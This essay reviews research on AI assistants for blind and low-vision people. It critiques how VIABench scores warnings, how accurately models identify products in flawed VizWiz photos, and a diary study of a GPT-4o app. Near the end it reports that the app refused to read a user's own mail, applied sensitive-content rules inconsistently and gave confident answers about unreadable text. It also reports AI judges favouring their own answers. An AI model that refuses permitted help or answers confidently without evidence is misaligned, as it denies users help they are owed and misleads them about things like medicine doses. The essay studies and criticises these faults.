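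Liu and colleagues say that 94% of the data comes from visually impaired people, but that is the share of hours. The share of videos is 70% (530 of 761). Trained annotators acted out the other 231 videos, which average about 45 seconds, compared with five minutes for the real ones. They did this mainly for the guidance task, because public videos rarely show anyone receiving guidance. All of the guidance data comes from sighted people acting as if they were blind, which neither percentage shows.

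### Students, a labelling company and a translator

The real videos come from YouTube, Bilibili and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Fourteen students first made about 3,500 annotations on 150 videos so the researchers could see which instructions people misunderstood. A commercial labelling company then did most of the annotation, with training videos and several rounds of checks. GPT-4o translated the annotations into English.

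For each event, an annotator marked the start and end of the period in which a warning would be useful. The annotator then chose one of 21 kinds of warning, such as an obstacle, a step or a finger over the lens, and wrote what the assistant should say. Annotators had to label every event, using only what was visible and without looking ahead in the video.

Some annotators saw a person turn right in the video and then added the instruction "turn right" at a point a few seconds earlier, although a model has no information about where the person wants to go. Liu and colleagues accept that instruction only when the view calls for it, for instance when there are walls ahead and on the left.

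Ignoring the sound is fair to models that receive only images. But a blind pedestrian can hear a scooter coming and feel a kerb with a cane, so annotators who use only the images will mark some unnecessary warnings. A blind annotator could have identified these, but Liu and colleagues report no blind or low-vision people among the annotators or reviewers.

Liu and colleagues also don't report asking the videos' creators for permission, paying them or consulting an ethics board. They say only that the clips they selected met ethical standards. They released the videos on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, under an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material. Researchers probably can't grant such broad rights to other people's videos without asking them.

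### Two metres or three

The annotators' start and end times are ground truth, just like the words of a reference answer. A model gets credit for a warning only if it gives the warning between those times. For obstacles, the start is the earliest moment a blind person should hear about the danger, and the end is the last moment they could still avoid it.

To make these judgements more consistent, Liu and colleagues defined a safe range of 1.5 to 2 metres ahead of the user and half a metre to each side. The model should warn the user about a woman with an umbrella who enters this range, but not yet about another woman further off. Some warnings don't depend on distance. If the camera is covered or the user drifts off a crosswalk, the model should speak at once.

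Liu and colleagues equate 1.5 to 2 metres with four to six average steps. That makes each step about 35 centimetres long, around half an ordinary adult's. Four to six ordinary steps come to 3 or 4 metres, so an annotator who counted steps would have started the window much earlier than one who estimated metres.

*EgoPro-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of unprompted help, uses an AI model to write its navigation messages. It instructs the model to write a message when an obstacle is within 3 metres, and not to write one when the path is clear for at least 5 metres. A warning about a pole 2.8 metres away would be on time in EgoPro-Bench but too early in VIABench.

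The right distance also depends on the user. *Personalized Dynamics Models for Adaptive Assistive Navigation Systems* (2018) measured how far people walked between hearing an instruction to turn and completing the turn. The distance varied widely and could reach several metres, so a warning at 2 metres would come too late for some users. Researchers could test each model with an early and a late window and publish both results.

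Some windows are very short. In one example, the assistant should say that there is a pedestrian ahead on the left and advise caution, in a window that opens at 0.89 seconds and closes at 1.85. Saying this at normal speed takes two or three seconds, so the assistant would still be talking after the window closed. If another annotator had opened the window half a second later, it would have been about half as long.

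A window for reading a sign lasts 0.51 seconds. The researchers sampled one frame per second for many of the models, so roughly half of all windows this short would contain no frame, and a model could speak during those only by luck. The window for a finger over the lens lasts more than ten seconds. This difference may partly explain why InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, spoke during 68% of the windows for a blocked camera but only 37% of those for obstacles.

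### A walk with ten events

VIABench scores warnings in two steps. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of events for which the model spoke inside the window. GPT-5 then marks those warnings against the annotator's text from 0 to 1, as it does for questions and guidance, but with separate criteria for each kind of warning, such as whether an escalator is running. The final score is

score = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ,

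where N is the number of events and sᵢ is the mark for event i, or 0 if the model missed it.

The paper describes the score as an average over only the events that the model caught, which doesn't match its formula. Under that description, a model that caught one event out of ten and described it perfectly would score 100%. The published results fit the formula better. InternVL3.5-8B had a recall of 43.0% and an average mark of 43.9% in a separate test of its wording. Multiplying the two gives 18.9%, close to its actual score of 18.5%.

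Suppose we compare three systems on a five-minute walk that has ten events, each with a three-second window. The first system speaks only when it detects a danger. The second describes the scenery every two seconds. The third names the nearest object and its position every two seconds.

| System | Times it speaks | Events caught | Average mark when caught | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
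| Selective | 8 | 6 | 0.8 | 60% | 48% |
| Describes the scenery | 150 | 10 | 0.04 | 100% | 4% |
| Names the nearest object | 150 | 10 | 0.6 | 100% | 60% |

The selective system scores (6 × 0.8) / 10 = 48%. The third system scores higher, although about 135 of its 150 messages fall outside every window. Neither formula subtracts anything for those messages, and an extra message that happens to land in another event's window can only raise the score.

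LiveCC, an open model that comments on live video, behaved much like the second system. Its recall of 75.8% was the highest that Liu and colleagues report, but it scored only 3.1 out of 100 for warnings. Dividing the score by the recall gives an average mark of about 0.04 for the warnings that came in time. Liu and colleagues explain that LiveCC narrates whatever is in view instead of following the task, and they rightly don't treat its recall as a success. But its low score comes entirely from the content of its comments, and constant commentary would not have lowered the score if the comments had been accurate warnings.

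Constant talk is a problem for blind people. *InSight* (2026), a phone assistant that announces objects automatically, names only one at a time because blind pedestrians listen to the sounds around them for orientation and danger. It speaks every three seconds by default, and users can change the interval. Fifteen visually impaired people consulted by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also needed assistants to demand as little mental effort as possible. Even a model that followed VIABench's annotators perfectly would speak quite often, since they made about one annotation every 12 seconds.

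*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does count false alarms. It tested 13 models on 481 videos that lead up to an accident and 259 without any risk. The videos came from dashboard cameras, home cameras and video generators, not from blind people. For the strictest score, a model's first warning had to name the right danger and come after the first visible sign of danger but at least one second before the accident.

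The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned at some point before the accident in 93.6% of the risky videos but met the strict standard in only 20.0%. Models that did better on the strict score also tended to give more false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave at least one in 81.9% of the ordinary driving videos and averaged 38.9 per video. Most of this would not have shown up in a benchmark that counted only whether a warning came before the accident. Human annotators still judge when the danger starts in these videos, and the researchers told them to choose the later moment when in doubt.

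Researchers could also set a limit on false alarms first and then compare how many events the models catch. *PROVIA* (2026), a system for spotting mistakes in first-person videos of step-by-step tasks, reports its results this way, at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 false alarm per minute. At 0.5 per minute, a system could give two or three unnecessary warnings during the ten-event walk, so the one that speaks 150 times would have to speak far less before it was compared with the selective one. VIABench's long videos would suit this scoring because most of them must include stretches where nothing needs saying. However, annotators would need to have labelled every event, since a correct warning about one they missed would count as a false alarm.

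### GPT-5's scores

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The scores are out of 100.

| Model | Warnings | Questions | Guidance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 | 25.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.5 | 39.5 | 20.1 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.8 | 38.9 | 27.1 | 13.6 |
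| LiveCC | 3.1 | 37.1 | 22.0 | 6.7 |

GPT-5's overall score is close to its score for warnings because warnings make up most of the items. The unweighted average of its three scores would be 45.5. Every event in the warning task also counts equally, whether the annotator wanted a warning about a wall at the end of the path or a row of chairs on the right.

The warning scores of the open and closed models are hard to compare because Liu and colleagues tested them differently. They gave GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini only the current frame. A single frame shows a pedestrian but often not whether they are coming closer, so GPT-5 might have done better with a few seconds of video.

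Most of the open models, such as InternVL, processed the whole video in one pass. After each frame, the researchers calculated how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" as the answer to whether the user should be warned:

P(warn) = e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the numbers that the model assigns to "yes" and "no". With a = 2 and b = 1, the probability of a warning is about 73%. This method lets the model take earlier frames into account. It is also faster, taking 77 seconds for a 53-second clip, compared with 345 seconds for asking about each frame separately. Researchers can't use it with closed models because it needs access to their internal values.

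The closed models also seem to have been tested on far fewer events. The open models' results fit totals of 41 crosswalk events and 25 sidewalk events. The closed models' results don't fit those totals, but they fit as few as 5 crosswalk events and 6 sidewalk events if the judge gave marks in tenths. Liu and colleagues call testing closed models prohibitively expensive, though in reference to another experiment. If the samples were this small, GPT-5's score of 6.0 for crosswalks is very weak evidence of how well it handles them, and its lead of about three points over InternVL for all warnings could be due to chance.

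GPT-5 may also have scored higher because it judged its own answers. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven AI judges assess help for visually impaired people. The strongest, the newer GPT-5.4, correctly diagnosed only 52.6% of answers with a single fault and had the highest rate of preferring its own answers, 94.2%. GPT-5 may not be equally biased, but its eight-point lead over Gemini in guidance needs confirmation from another judge, preferably a human. Its lead over the open models in questions and guidance is probably too large for such a bias to explain fully.

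None of these scores accounts for how long a model takes to reply. With 32 frames on a single GPU, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds and InternVL3.5 about 15.5. Someone walking a metre per second would cover more than 4 metres in the first case and 15 in the second, so they would reach an obstacle 2 metres away before either model replied. VIABench treats a warning as given at the frame that triggered it, so a model can get full marks for a warning that the user would hear only after the collision.

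### Guidance on a fixed recording

In one of the acted guidance clips, the user wants to find the fifth-floor button in a lift. The buttons are out of view at first, so the model is expected to tell the user to move the camera slightly to the right. Later the user's hand is on the door-close button, and the model should tell them to move their hand down three places. Finally, it should confirm that they have found the right button.

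Suppose a model wrongly says "left" in its first instruction. A real user would turn the camera further away from the buttons, and the model would next see a bare wall. But in the recording, the actor moves the camera to the right, and the dialogue continues as if the model had said "right". The model then sees a hand on the door button, and if its other two answers are correct, it scores 2 out of 3. A real user might still be facing the wall, or might have noticed the mistake and asked again. The recording can't show which, because the actor moved before the model said anything.

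A good instruction can also lose marks because it differs from the reference answer. Another model might suggest feeling for the raised numbers beside the buttons, which could be quicker for an experienced blind traveller. The video doesn't show anyone trying this, so it can't be used to check whether the suggestion works.

The actors probably also make the guidance look easier to follow than it is. A sighted person who hears "slightly to the right" can see when to stop. *Sonification of guidance data during road crossing for people with visual impairments* (2015) tested spoken and musical cues for crossing the road. One participant took 28 seconds the first time and 104 the second, with the same kind of cue. The second time, they thought the crosswalk was on their right when it was on their left. A replayed clip can't show this kind of misunderstanding.

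Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the acting creates a gap between their data and real behaviour, and they plan to record real guidance with blind communities. Sighted stand-ins are not unusual in this field. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024), a systematic review, found that only 16 of the 85 papers it examined on this point included at least one participant with a visual impairment. The review calls testing with blindfolded sighted people inappropriate.

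Simulating the user is one way to find out what happens after a wrong instruction. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had AI models play people who cook, tidy a flat or change phone settings while another model guides them. The simulated person may follow bad advice, which then changes the scene. With the best assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, simulated users finished an average of 53.5% of the tasks in time, including 89.3% for phone settings and 14.2% for tidying the flat.

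This set-up can also measure how much slow replies reduce success. In the cooking tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest success rate, 60.9%, when every model's reply arrived after the same short delay. With the models' actual delays, its rate fell to 33.1%, and Muse Glimmer, a weaker but faster model from Meta, had the highest rate, 42.7%. VIABench's rankings might change similarly if its scoring took the lateness of warnings into account.

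But the simulated users are not blind. They receive a description of everything in the room and can carry out a command such as "go to the nearest pan" without searching, though finding the pan may be the hardest part for a blind person. The simulated users also talk to the assistant much more often than the 45 people who tried the same cooking tasks. The simulation therefore shows how a wrong instruction can ruin a task, but not how a blind person would search for the lift button or notice by touch that the advice was wrong.

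Tests with real users can show this, though usually with few people. Twelve blind and low-vision people tried *Touvigation* (2026), a system that guides people to an object and helps them grasp it. They found objects more often and faster with it, and felt safer. Each new model would need another round of sessions, whereas researchers can test any number of models on VIABench's recordings with little extra work.

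## Relabelled product photos: how blur and framing change accuracy

Researchers can write better answers for existing photos instead of recording new ones. Garg and colleagues did this with 1,859 VizWiz photos of packaged food, medicine and household goods, using a survey of blind and low-vision people to help decide what a good answer should contain. In 2025 they tested four models on the photos to measure how much accuracy a model loses when a photo is blurred, badly framed or rotated.

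### What people need to know about a product

The 86 respondents were regular users of AI image descriptions, and more than 80% had a bachelor's degree, so they may cope with these tools better than most. About two thirds said they would mostly or always use AI alone to read a food label, identify toiletries or identify an unknown item at home. For medicine labels, 45% said this, even though several AI tools warn against this use.

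Most people needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted. A benchmark that scores each photo separately therefore doesn't measure how often people eventually get that information.

Respondents also rated how often they encountered different errors, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). They rated accurate captions that left out something critical as the most frequent, with an average of 3.82, and completely made-up captions as the least frequent, with 2.66. One person wanted the colour name of a lipstick and heard everything on the packaging except that. Another heard "beans" but not which kind. For a third, a tool identified canned pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic.

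These ratings can only include errors that people noticed, and plausible made-up captions are easy to miss. More than half of the respondents rarely or never checked captions with a sighted person. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which BLV participants caught only half of the mistakes a recogniser made with common foods. Made-up captions may therefore be more common than the survey suggests.

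The researchers turned the complaints into three labels for each photo: the product (such as cereal), the brand (Kellogg's) and the variety (Corn Pops). A caption had to get all three right to count as correct. Respondents also wanted ingredients and expiry dates, but the researchers could not read these reliably enough in the photos, so a caption can count as correct even if it leaves them out.

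Blind and low-vision people influenced what the labels cover, but they did not write the labels or score the captions. Everyone on the research team was sighted.

### Why the existing captions were not good enough

Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already collected five captions per photo from crowdworkers for *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*. They asked workers to describe everything that might be important to a blind person, but also to summarise any important text and not use all the specific phrases they saw. "A can of beans on a kitchen counter" follows these instructions well, but it is the kind of caption the survey respondents complained about.

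The pay also did little to encourage careful reading. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) reports that workers received 13.2 cents per photo and took 47 seconds on average to caption it, or about $10 an hour. The total of 3,736 hours for 195,905 captions gives 69 seconds each, or about $7 an hour, but that total probably includes time spent on the other questions about each photo. By contrast, Garg and colleagues had four researchers work on the flawed photos for more than three months.

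Better reference captions would not have solved the problem of scoring by word overlap. In the simplest version,

overlap = matching words / words in the caption.

Suppose the reference is "a can of Sweet Harvest peach slices in heavy syrup".

| Caption | Overlap | For somebody allergic to peaches |
|---|---|---|
| "a can of Sweet Harvest pear slices in heavy syrup" | 9/10 = 90% | Dangerous |
| "a can of slices in syrup" | 6/6 = 100% | Useless |
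| "Sweet Harvest sliced peaches, tinned, with heavy syrup" | 4/8 = 50% | Correct |

The measures used in practice are more elaborate. Some compare whole phrases or penalise short captions, and others accept synonyms. But one wrong noun in a long caption still lowers the score only slightly, because the scoring doesn't single out "peach" as the word that matters.

Other measures, such as CLIPScore, estimate how well a caption fits the image without using a reference caption. Garg and colleagues point out that a poor photo can distort that estimate too. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) reports from experiments with BLV participants that a description's usefulness depends on where the image appears, which these measures ignore. Garg and colleagues also decided against a model judge, because it might accept near misses such as Diet Coke for Coke Zero, and read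 all the captions themselves.

### From 23,431 photos to 1,859

The researchers started with the VizWiz photos released for training models. For each photo, five crowdworkers had already marked whether they could recognise the content, whether the photo contained text, and which flaws it had.

| Photos kept | Clear | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training photos | | | 23,431 |
| Most workers could describe it, and it contained text | | | 14,398 |
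| At least four workers saw no flaw, or agreed on one | 2,599 | 5,432 | 8,031 |
| One packaged product in view | 729 | 1,696 | 2,425 |
| Researchers could confirm the product | 729 | 1,130 | 1,859 |

The researchers kept only photos with text, which was a quick way to find products because most packets have some. They next removed 6,367 photos on which the workers agreed less, for example because three saw blur and two did not. They then dropped clear photos with even mild distortion. This makes the comparison clean, but many everyday photos are neither perfect nor badly flawed, and the test excludes most of them.

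The researchers manually removed photos of books, clothes, banknotes and printed papers, as well as photos showing more than one product. They labelled the remaining photos, looking online for pictures of the product when unsure. A second researcher checked every label, and the researchers dropped a photo if the two could not agree on its label or if it showed only a barcode.

The last step removed hardly any of the clear photos but a third of the flawed ones. GPT-4.1 correctly identified the product in 846 of the remaining 1,130 flawed photos, or 74.9%. If the removed photos were included and the model had failed on all of them, its accuracy would have been about 50%. That is the worst case, and it would be unfair to count a photo as the model's error when four researchers with a search engine couldn't name the product. But the person who sent the photo still needed a reply, even if the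 best one was a request to turn the packet round.

The first step had already removed photos that most workers found unrecognisable, which make up about 9% of the whole VizWiz collection according to Gurari and colleagues. The rule allowed photos that two of the five workers could not recognise, but at least four workers could describe each flawed photo in the final test.

This filtering probably affects photos of medicine more than photos of cereal. Garg and colleagues cite a study by Davis and colleagues in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages were legible. The filtering would have removed most of the illegible ones, although a wrong answer about them could do the most harm.

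### Scoring 7,436 captions

Each of the four models wrote one caption per photo, for a total of 7,436 captions. The researchers scored each caption without knowing which model had written it or which flaws the crowdworkers had marked in the photo. They accepted small spelling mistakes and synonyms such as "soda" and "soft drink", but not "grilled chicken" for fried chicken.

To check that they applied the rules in the same way, all four first scored the same 200 captions. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.859. The formula is

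α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

so they disagreed about 14% as often as they would have by guessing. This is good agreement for a task with so many borderline cases. They then divided up the rest and discussed any captions they were unsure about.

Some odd grading decisions remain. Molmo attributed Honey Nut Cheerios to Kellogg's, although General Mills makes them, and still got full marks. This error would not hurt a shopper. GPT-4.1 correctly named a box of Mucinex expectorant but left out "maximum strength", and its caption counted as wrong. That is strict but sensible for a medicine, yet the caption got the same zero as Gemini's, which called a tin of kidney beans strawberries in syrup. A developer would learn much more from separate scores for product, brand and variety.

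### Accuracy by type of flaw

| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Two or more flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

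The models recognise nearly all of the products in good photos. It helps that most of the products are American, and some of these public photos may have been in the models' training data. Accuracy still falls when the photo is poor, most of all for the two open models, Llama and Molmo, which are the ones people can run on their own hardware without sending pictures to a company.

When part of a product is out of frame, the models guess from what is visible. GPT-4.1 identified a bag of detergent pods from the end of the word "Tide" and some familiar colours. The same kind of guess led it to misidentify a blue 12-pack of Sprite with "zero" on the side as Dr Pepper. The other three models identified the 12-pack as Pepsi.

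Very small differences between photos can matter. In one blurred, sideways photo of the Mucinex box, half of the first letter was out of the frame, and all four models failed. In a second photo the whole letter was visible, and three of the four succeeded. Pairs like this are useful because the product stays the same, whereas the blurred and clear photos in the table may also differ in what they show.

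Rotation should be the easiest flaw to fix, because software can turn a photo upright before a model processes it. The crowdworkers who judged these photos recognisable could rotate them and zoom in, while the models received each photo unaltered. This difference in tools may explain part of the gap between people and models. A developer could test this by letting a model crop, rotate and search online.

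### The overall score depends on the mix of photos

GPT-4.1 was right about 718 clear photos and 846 flawed ones, so its overall accuracy is

(718 + 846) / 1,859 = 84.1%.

The same calculation gives 81.1% for Gemini, 60.6% for Llama and 56.0% for Molmo. But the researchers' selection rules produced the mix of 39% clear and 61% flawed photos, and another mix would give another score:

overall accuracy = c × 98.5% + (1 − c) × 74.9%,

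where c is the share of clear photos.

| Share of clear photos | GPT-4.1's overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96.1% |
| 48.4% | 86.3% |
| 39.2%, as in the test | 84.1% |
| 10% | 77.2% |

A company could advertise the first figure and a critic could quote the last for the same model. The 48.4% comes from Chiu and colleagues, who counted a photo as having no flaws if at least two of five crowdworkers said so. It is the best available estimate for VizWiz as a whole, though an imperfect one. Many of the other 51.6% have milder flaws than the photos in this test, which would raise the score, and some are unrecognisable, which would lower it.

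Some respondents had disabilities that made it hard to hold a phone still, and the bottom rows of the table may be more accurate for them. An app maker could estimate c from its own users' photos and report accuracy separately for clear and flawed photos.

### Odds are not accuracy

Garg and colleagues also report that blur reduces the odds of a correct identification by 88.3%. Accuracy fell by much less than that, from 98% to a level well above the 11% or so that an 88.3% cut in accuracy would leave.

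The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how much each flaw changes the natural logarithm of the odds. For GPT-4.1, with an ordinary flat label and no other flaws, the estimate is

ln(odds) = 3.64 − 2.14 × blur,

where blur is 1 for a blurred photo and 0 otherwise.

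Without blur, the odds are e^3.64, or about 38 correct answers for each wrong one, which is an accuracy of 97.4%. With blur, they are e^1.50, or about 4.5 to 1, which is 81.7%. The odds have fallen by 88%, but accuracy has fallen by about 16 percentage points. That may sound too mild to somebody who depends on the answers, because the share of wrong ones has risen about sevenfold, from 2.6% to 18.3%.

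Percentage changes in odds are also a poor way to compare models. This table uses the separate regression that the researchers ran for each model.

| Model | Fall in odds from blur | Predicted accuracy without blur | Predicted accuracy with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8% | 98.4% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 95.5% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.3% | 85.7% | 48.4% |
| Molmo 72B | 82.4% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

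GPT-4.1 is the model most affected by blur when the effect is measured in odds. Blur lowers its accuracy by 19 percentage points and Llama's by 37. Both comparisons are mathematically correct, but a blind person choosing between the two models needs the accuracy comparison.

Adding up the effects of several flaws is also misleading. If blur and bad framing lowered GPT-4.1's odds of being correct independently, its predicted accuracy on photos with both would be about 24%. The regression includes a correction for photos with both flaws, which raises the prediction to 70%, close to the observed 71.1%. Cutting off part of the label apparently does less damage when the photo is already blurred, perhaps because the blur has made the small print unreadable.

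### An earlier gap: CLIP on blind people's photos

In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text and underlies many other systems, including CLIPScore. They tested 25 versions of CLIP, each of which had to choose the right object name from a list. The models were on average 15 percentage points less accurate on photos and video frames from ORBIT and VizWiz than on two standard collections of pictures from the web. The gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points across versions.

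Accuracy also depended on what the pictures showed. On ORBIT's clean videos, CLIP recognised 58.9% of everyday objects but 36.5% of those that only BLV people use, such as guide canes and braille displays. The captions in three large training collections mentioned disability objects 16 to 17 times less often than other objects. Garg and colleagues tested supermarket products, so they did not measure this gap.

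Showing CLIP five pictures of each object reduced the accuracy gap between everyday objects and the broader group of disability objects (which includes things like dog collars) from 17.1 to 2.1 points when the object was alone. In cluttered scenes, a gap of 14.6 points remained.

The rest of the problem was image quality. Massiceti and colleagues also used logistic regression, but converted the results to percentage points because log-odds are hard to interpret.

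| Flaw | Change in accuracy, ORBIT | Change in accuracy, VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 points | −1 point |
| Rotation or unusual viewpoint | −9 points | −8 points |
| Something in the way | −9 points | −14 points |
| Poor lighting | −23 points | −8 points |

Blur lowered CLIP's accuracy on VizWiz photos by only one point, compared with about 16 for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 is far more capable. This is probably because the two models were given different tasks. CLIP had to choose from a list of objects, and a blurred outline is often enough to choose "can", but GPT-4.1 had to name the brand and variety, which requires reading the label.

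CLIP's accuracy on ORBIT was higher when pictures were badly framed. Contributors had started each recording with the phone close to the object, so the badly framed pictures were often close-ups, which are easier to recognise. The apparent benefit comes from the filming instructions, and a developer who didn't know this might conclude that framing doesn't matter.

### When a model should say that it can't tell

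In one photo from the product test, only part of the logo on a tin of Manwich sloppy joe sauce was visible. GPT-4.1 described a tomato-based product and added that the brand was not fully visible, while Gemini called it Campbell's tomato soup. The test counted both captions as wrong, which is a limitation because only GPT-4.1's would prompt a user to take another photo.

GPT-4.1 gave this warning even though the prompt for all four models told them not to mention blur or other camera faults, or to say that an object was only partly visible. This instruction keeps captions short and comparable, but it discourages honest replies about the blurred or badly framed photos the test is about. The accuracy figures are still useful for measuring what the models can read, but they are a poor guide to how often an assistant with better instructions would mislead someone.

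Garg and colleagues recommend partial abstention, in which a model gives only the details it is confident about. For the kidney beans that Gemini misidentified as strawberries, the caption might be "a Great Value can; I can't read what is in it". Scoring such captions would require at least three categories (correct, incomplete and wrong) instead of two.

The prompt also matters when researchers test abstention directly. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks, including VizWiz, for explicitly prompting models to identify unanswerable questions. A model may do this when prompted but still invent an answer when a user asks only what is in a tin.

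GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are no longer their makers' best models, and newer ones may well read blurred labels better. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on blurred scientific figures. The model's descriptions scored 88.9 out of 100 when the context could supply the missing information and 81.7 when it could not. This suggests that newer models still do worse when they cannot infer what the blur hides, but charts in a paper are very different from a packet held at an angle in a dim kitchen.

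*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) proposes a measure that would suit product photos. The test gradually reduces the visibility in 1,000 ordinary pictures and records when a model starts giving wrong answers and when it starts responding that it can't see. The distance between the two points is the model's blind spot. For a shopper, a model with a small blind spot might be safer than a more accurate one whose answers never express doubt.

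Measuring how blur changes accuracy requires photos of the same packet at many levels of blur, which VizWiz users rarely sent. Garg and colleagues suggest artificially blurring clear photos to train models, but they want researchers to check the results against real photos. The blurred photos could also be used for testing. A finding by Chiu and colleagues supports the need for checking. None of the five existing image-quality measures they applied to the VizWiz photos could separate the recognisable ones from the unrecognisable ones, possibly because artificial distortions look different from those of a real camera.

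## A two-week diary study and a live video test: assistance measured in use

Garg and colleagues could check whether a caption named the right beans, but they couldn't ask the people who sent the photos whether the caption would have helped. In a diary study, researchers can ask, because participants use an assistant in daily life, record each use and report how it went. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 BLV people keep a diary for two weeks, and collected 551 entries with 626 questions between October and December 2024.

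The researchers built their own phone app, VisionPal, because commercial apps do not let outsiders collect usage data. It works much like Seeing AI. The user takes a photo, OpenAI's GPT-4o describes it in one sentence, and the user can then ask questions about it. Afterward, the user fills in a short survey about what they wanted, where they were, any problems, how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the information. The researchers kept the first description short so that people would have a reason to ask for more. They gave the model no other rules, so the results may not hold for commercial apps that add their own instructions.

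About two thirds of the uses were at home. One man who was preparing to move house asked for help to find a particular delivery among his boxes. A Paralympic athlete checked on her guide dog while on a treadmill, and an artist wanted to know how his clay sculptures would look to a sighted person.

### A flat fee of $100

Participants came through the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, a nonprofit in San Francisco. They were 19 to 75 years old, and 13 identified as blind and seven as having low vision. Each received $100 for an introductory session of about an hour, two weeks of entries and an interview of 60 to 90 minutes. The paper gives no time per entry. If each took five minutes, including the survey, then

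hourly pay = $100 / (session hours + entries × 5/60).

| Participant | Entries | Total hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest entries | 5 | 2.4 to 2.9 | $34 to $41 |
| Average | 27.6 | 4.3 to 4.8 | $21 to $23 |
| Most entries | 62 | 7.2 to 7.7 | $13 to $14 |

At ten minutes per entry, the average falls to $14 or $15 an hour. A flat fee pays the most active people the least per hour, but it gives nobody a reason to invent entries for money. Some of this time probably replaced time people would have spent with another app.

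### Scoring descriptions and replies

The researchers gave each first description 3 points if it contained no hallucination, 2 if it contained one, and 1 if it contained two or more. The mean was

(505 × 3 + 41 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 550 = 2.91.

This scale does not penalize omissions. For a photo of a box of antibiotics, "a box on a kitchen counter" would get full marks. The scale also starts at 1, so a model that made two mistakes in every description would still score a third of the maximum. A clearer measure is the share of descriptions with at least one false statement, which was 8.2% (45 of 550).

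The researchers first set aside the unanswerable follow-up questions. In their example, a photo can show whether a cat is awake but not what the cat is feeling. They judged 549 of the 626 questions answerable and graded the replies to those.

| Grade | Meaning | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answered the question fully, without errors | 311 | 56.6% |
| Partially correct | Left something out but contained nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
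| Partially incorrect | Mixed true and false information | 43 | 7.8% |
| Incorrect | Contained only false information | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstained | Stated that the app could not give the information | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored | Contained only unrelated information | 4 | 0.7% |
| No response | Technical failure | 18 | 3.3% |

Three researchers coded two people's diaries together and divided up the rest. One of them then reviewed all the codes. They do not report how often they disagreed, whereas Garg and colleagues reported this for the product captions.

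### What the 22.2% counts

The paper's abstract reports that 22.2% of answers were incorrect. This figure combines the "incorrect" and "partially incorrect" grades, so it includes a recipe with one wrong cooking time.

| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with only false information | 79 / 549 | 14.4% |
| Replies with any false information | 122 / 549 | 22.2% |
| The same, as a share of questions the app answered | 122 / 468 | 26.1% |
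| The same, as a share of all questions | 122 / 626 to 199 / 626 | 19.5% to 31.8% |

The last row is a range because the paper does not report how the app replied to the 77 unanswerable questions. The lower figure assumes that none of those replies contained invented information, and the upper figure assumes that all of them did. The 26.1% figure is the most useful one for somebody deciding whether to believe an answer.

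Elsewhere in the paper, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues call the same 22% hallucinations, using the term broadly to cover different faults. One kind of error was misreading a medicine's strength, such as giving 100 mg instead of 200 mg. In another case, GPT-4o told a man that his printer had braille markings when it had none. A sharper photo might prevent the first mistake but probably not the second.

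The app declined to answer 10.8% of the time, but all 59 of these abstentions were on questions that the photo could answer, so the abstention rate is not a good measure of caution. Many abstentions came from the model's rules about sensitive content, which it applied inconsistently. It refused to read one participant's envelope but transcribed another's letter in full, including details of his salary. When text was unreadable, it tended to give a confident answer anyway. A good assistant would read people their own mail and admit when it can't make out the text.

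### Why the replies were worse than the descriptions

About 8% of the descriptions contained something false, compared with 26% of the answers to follow-up questions. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that developers train models on human ratings, which reward plausible answers and penalise uncertain ones. They also cite evidence that models become less reliable as conversations get longer.

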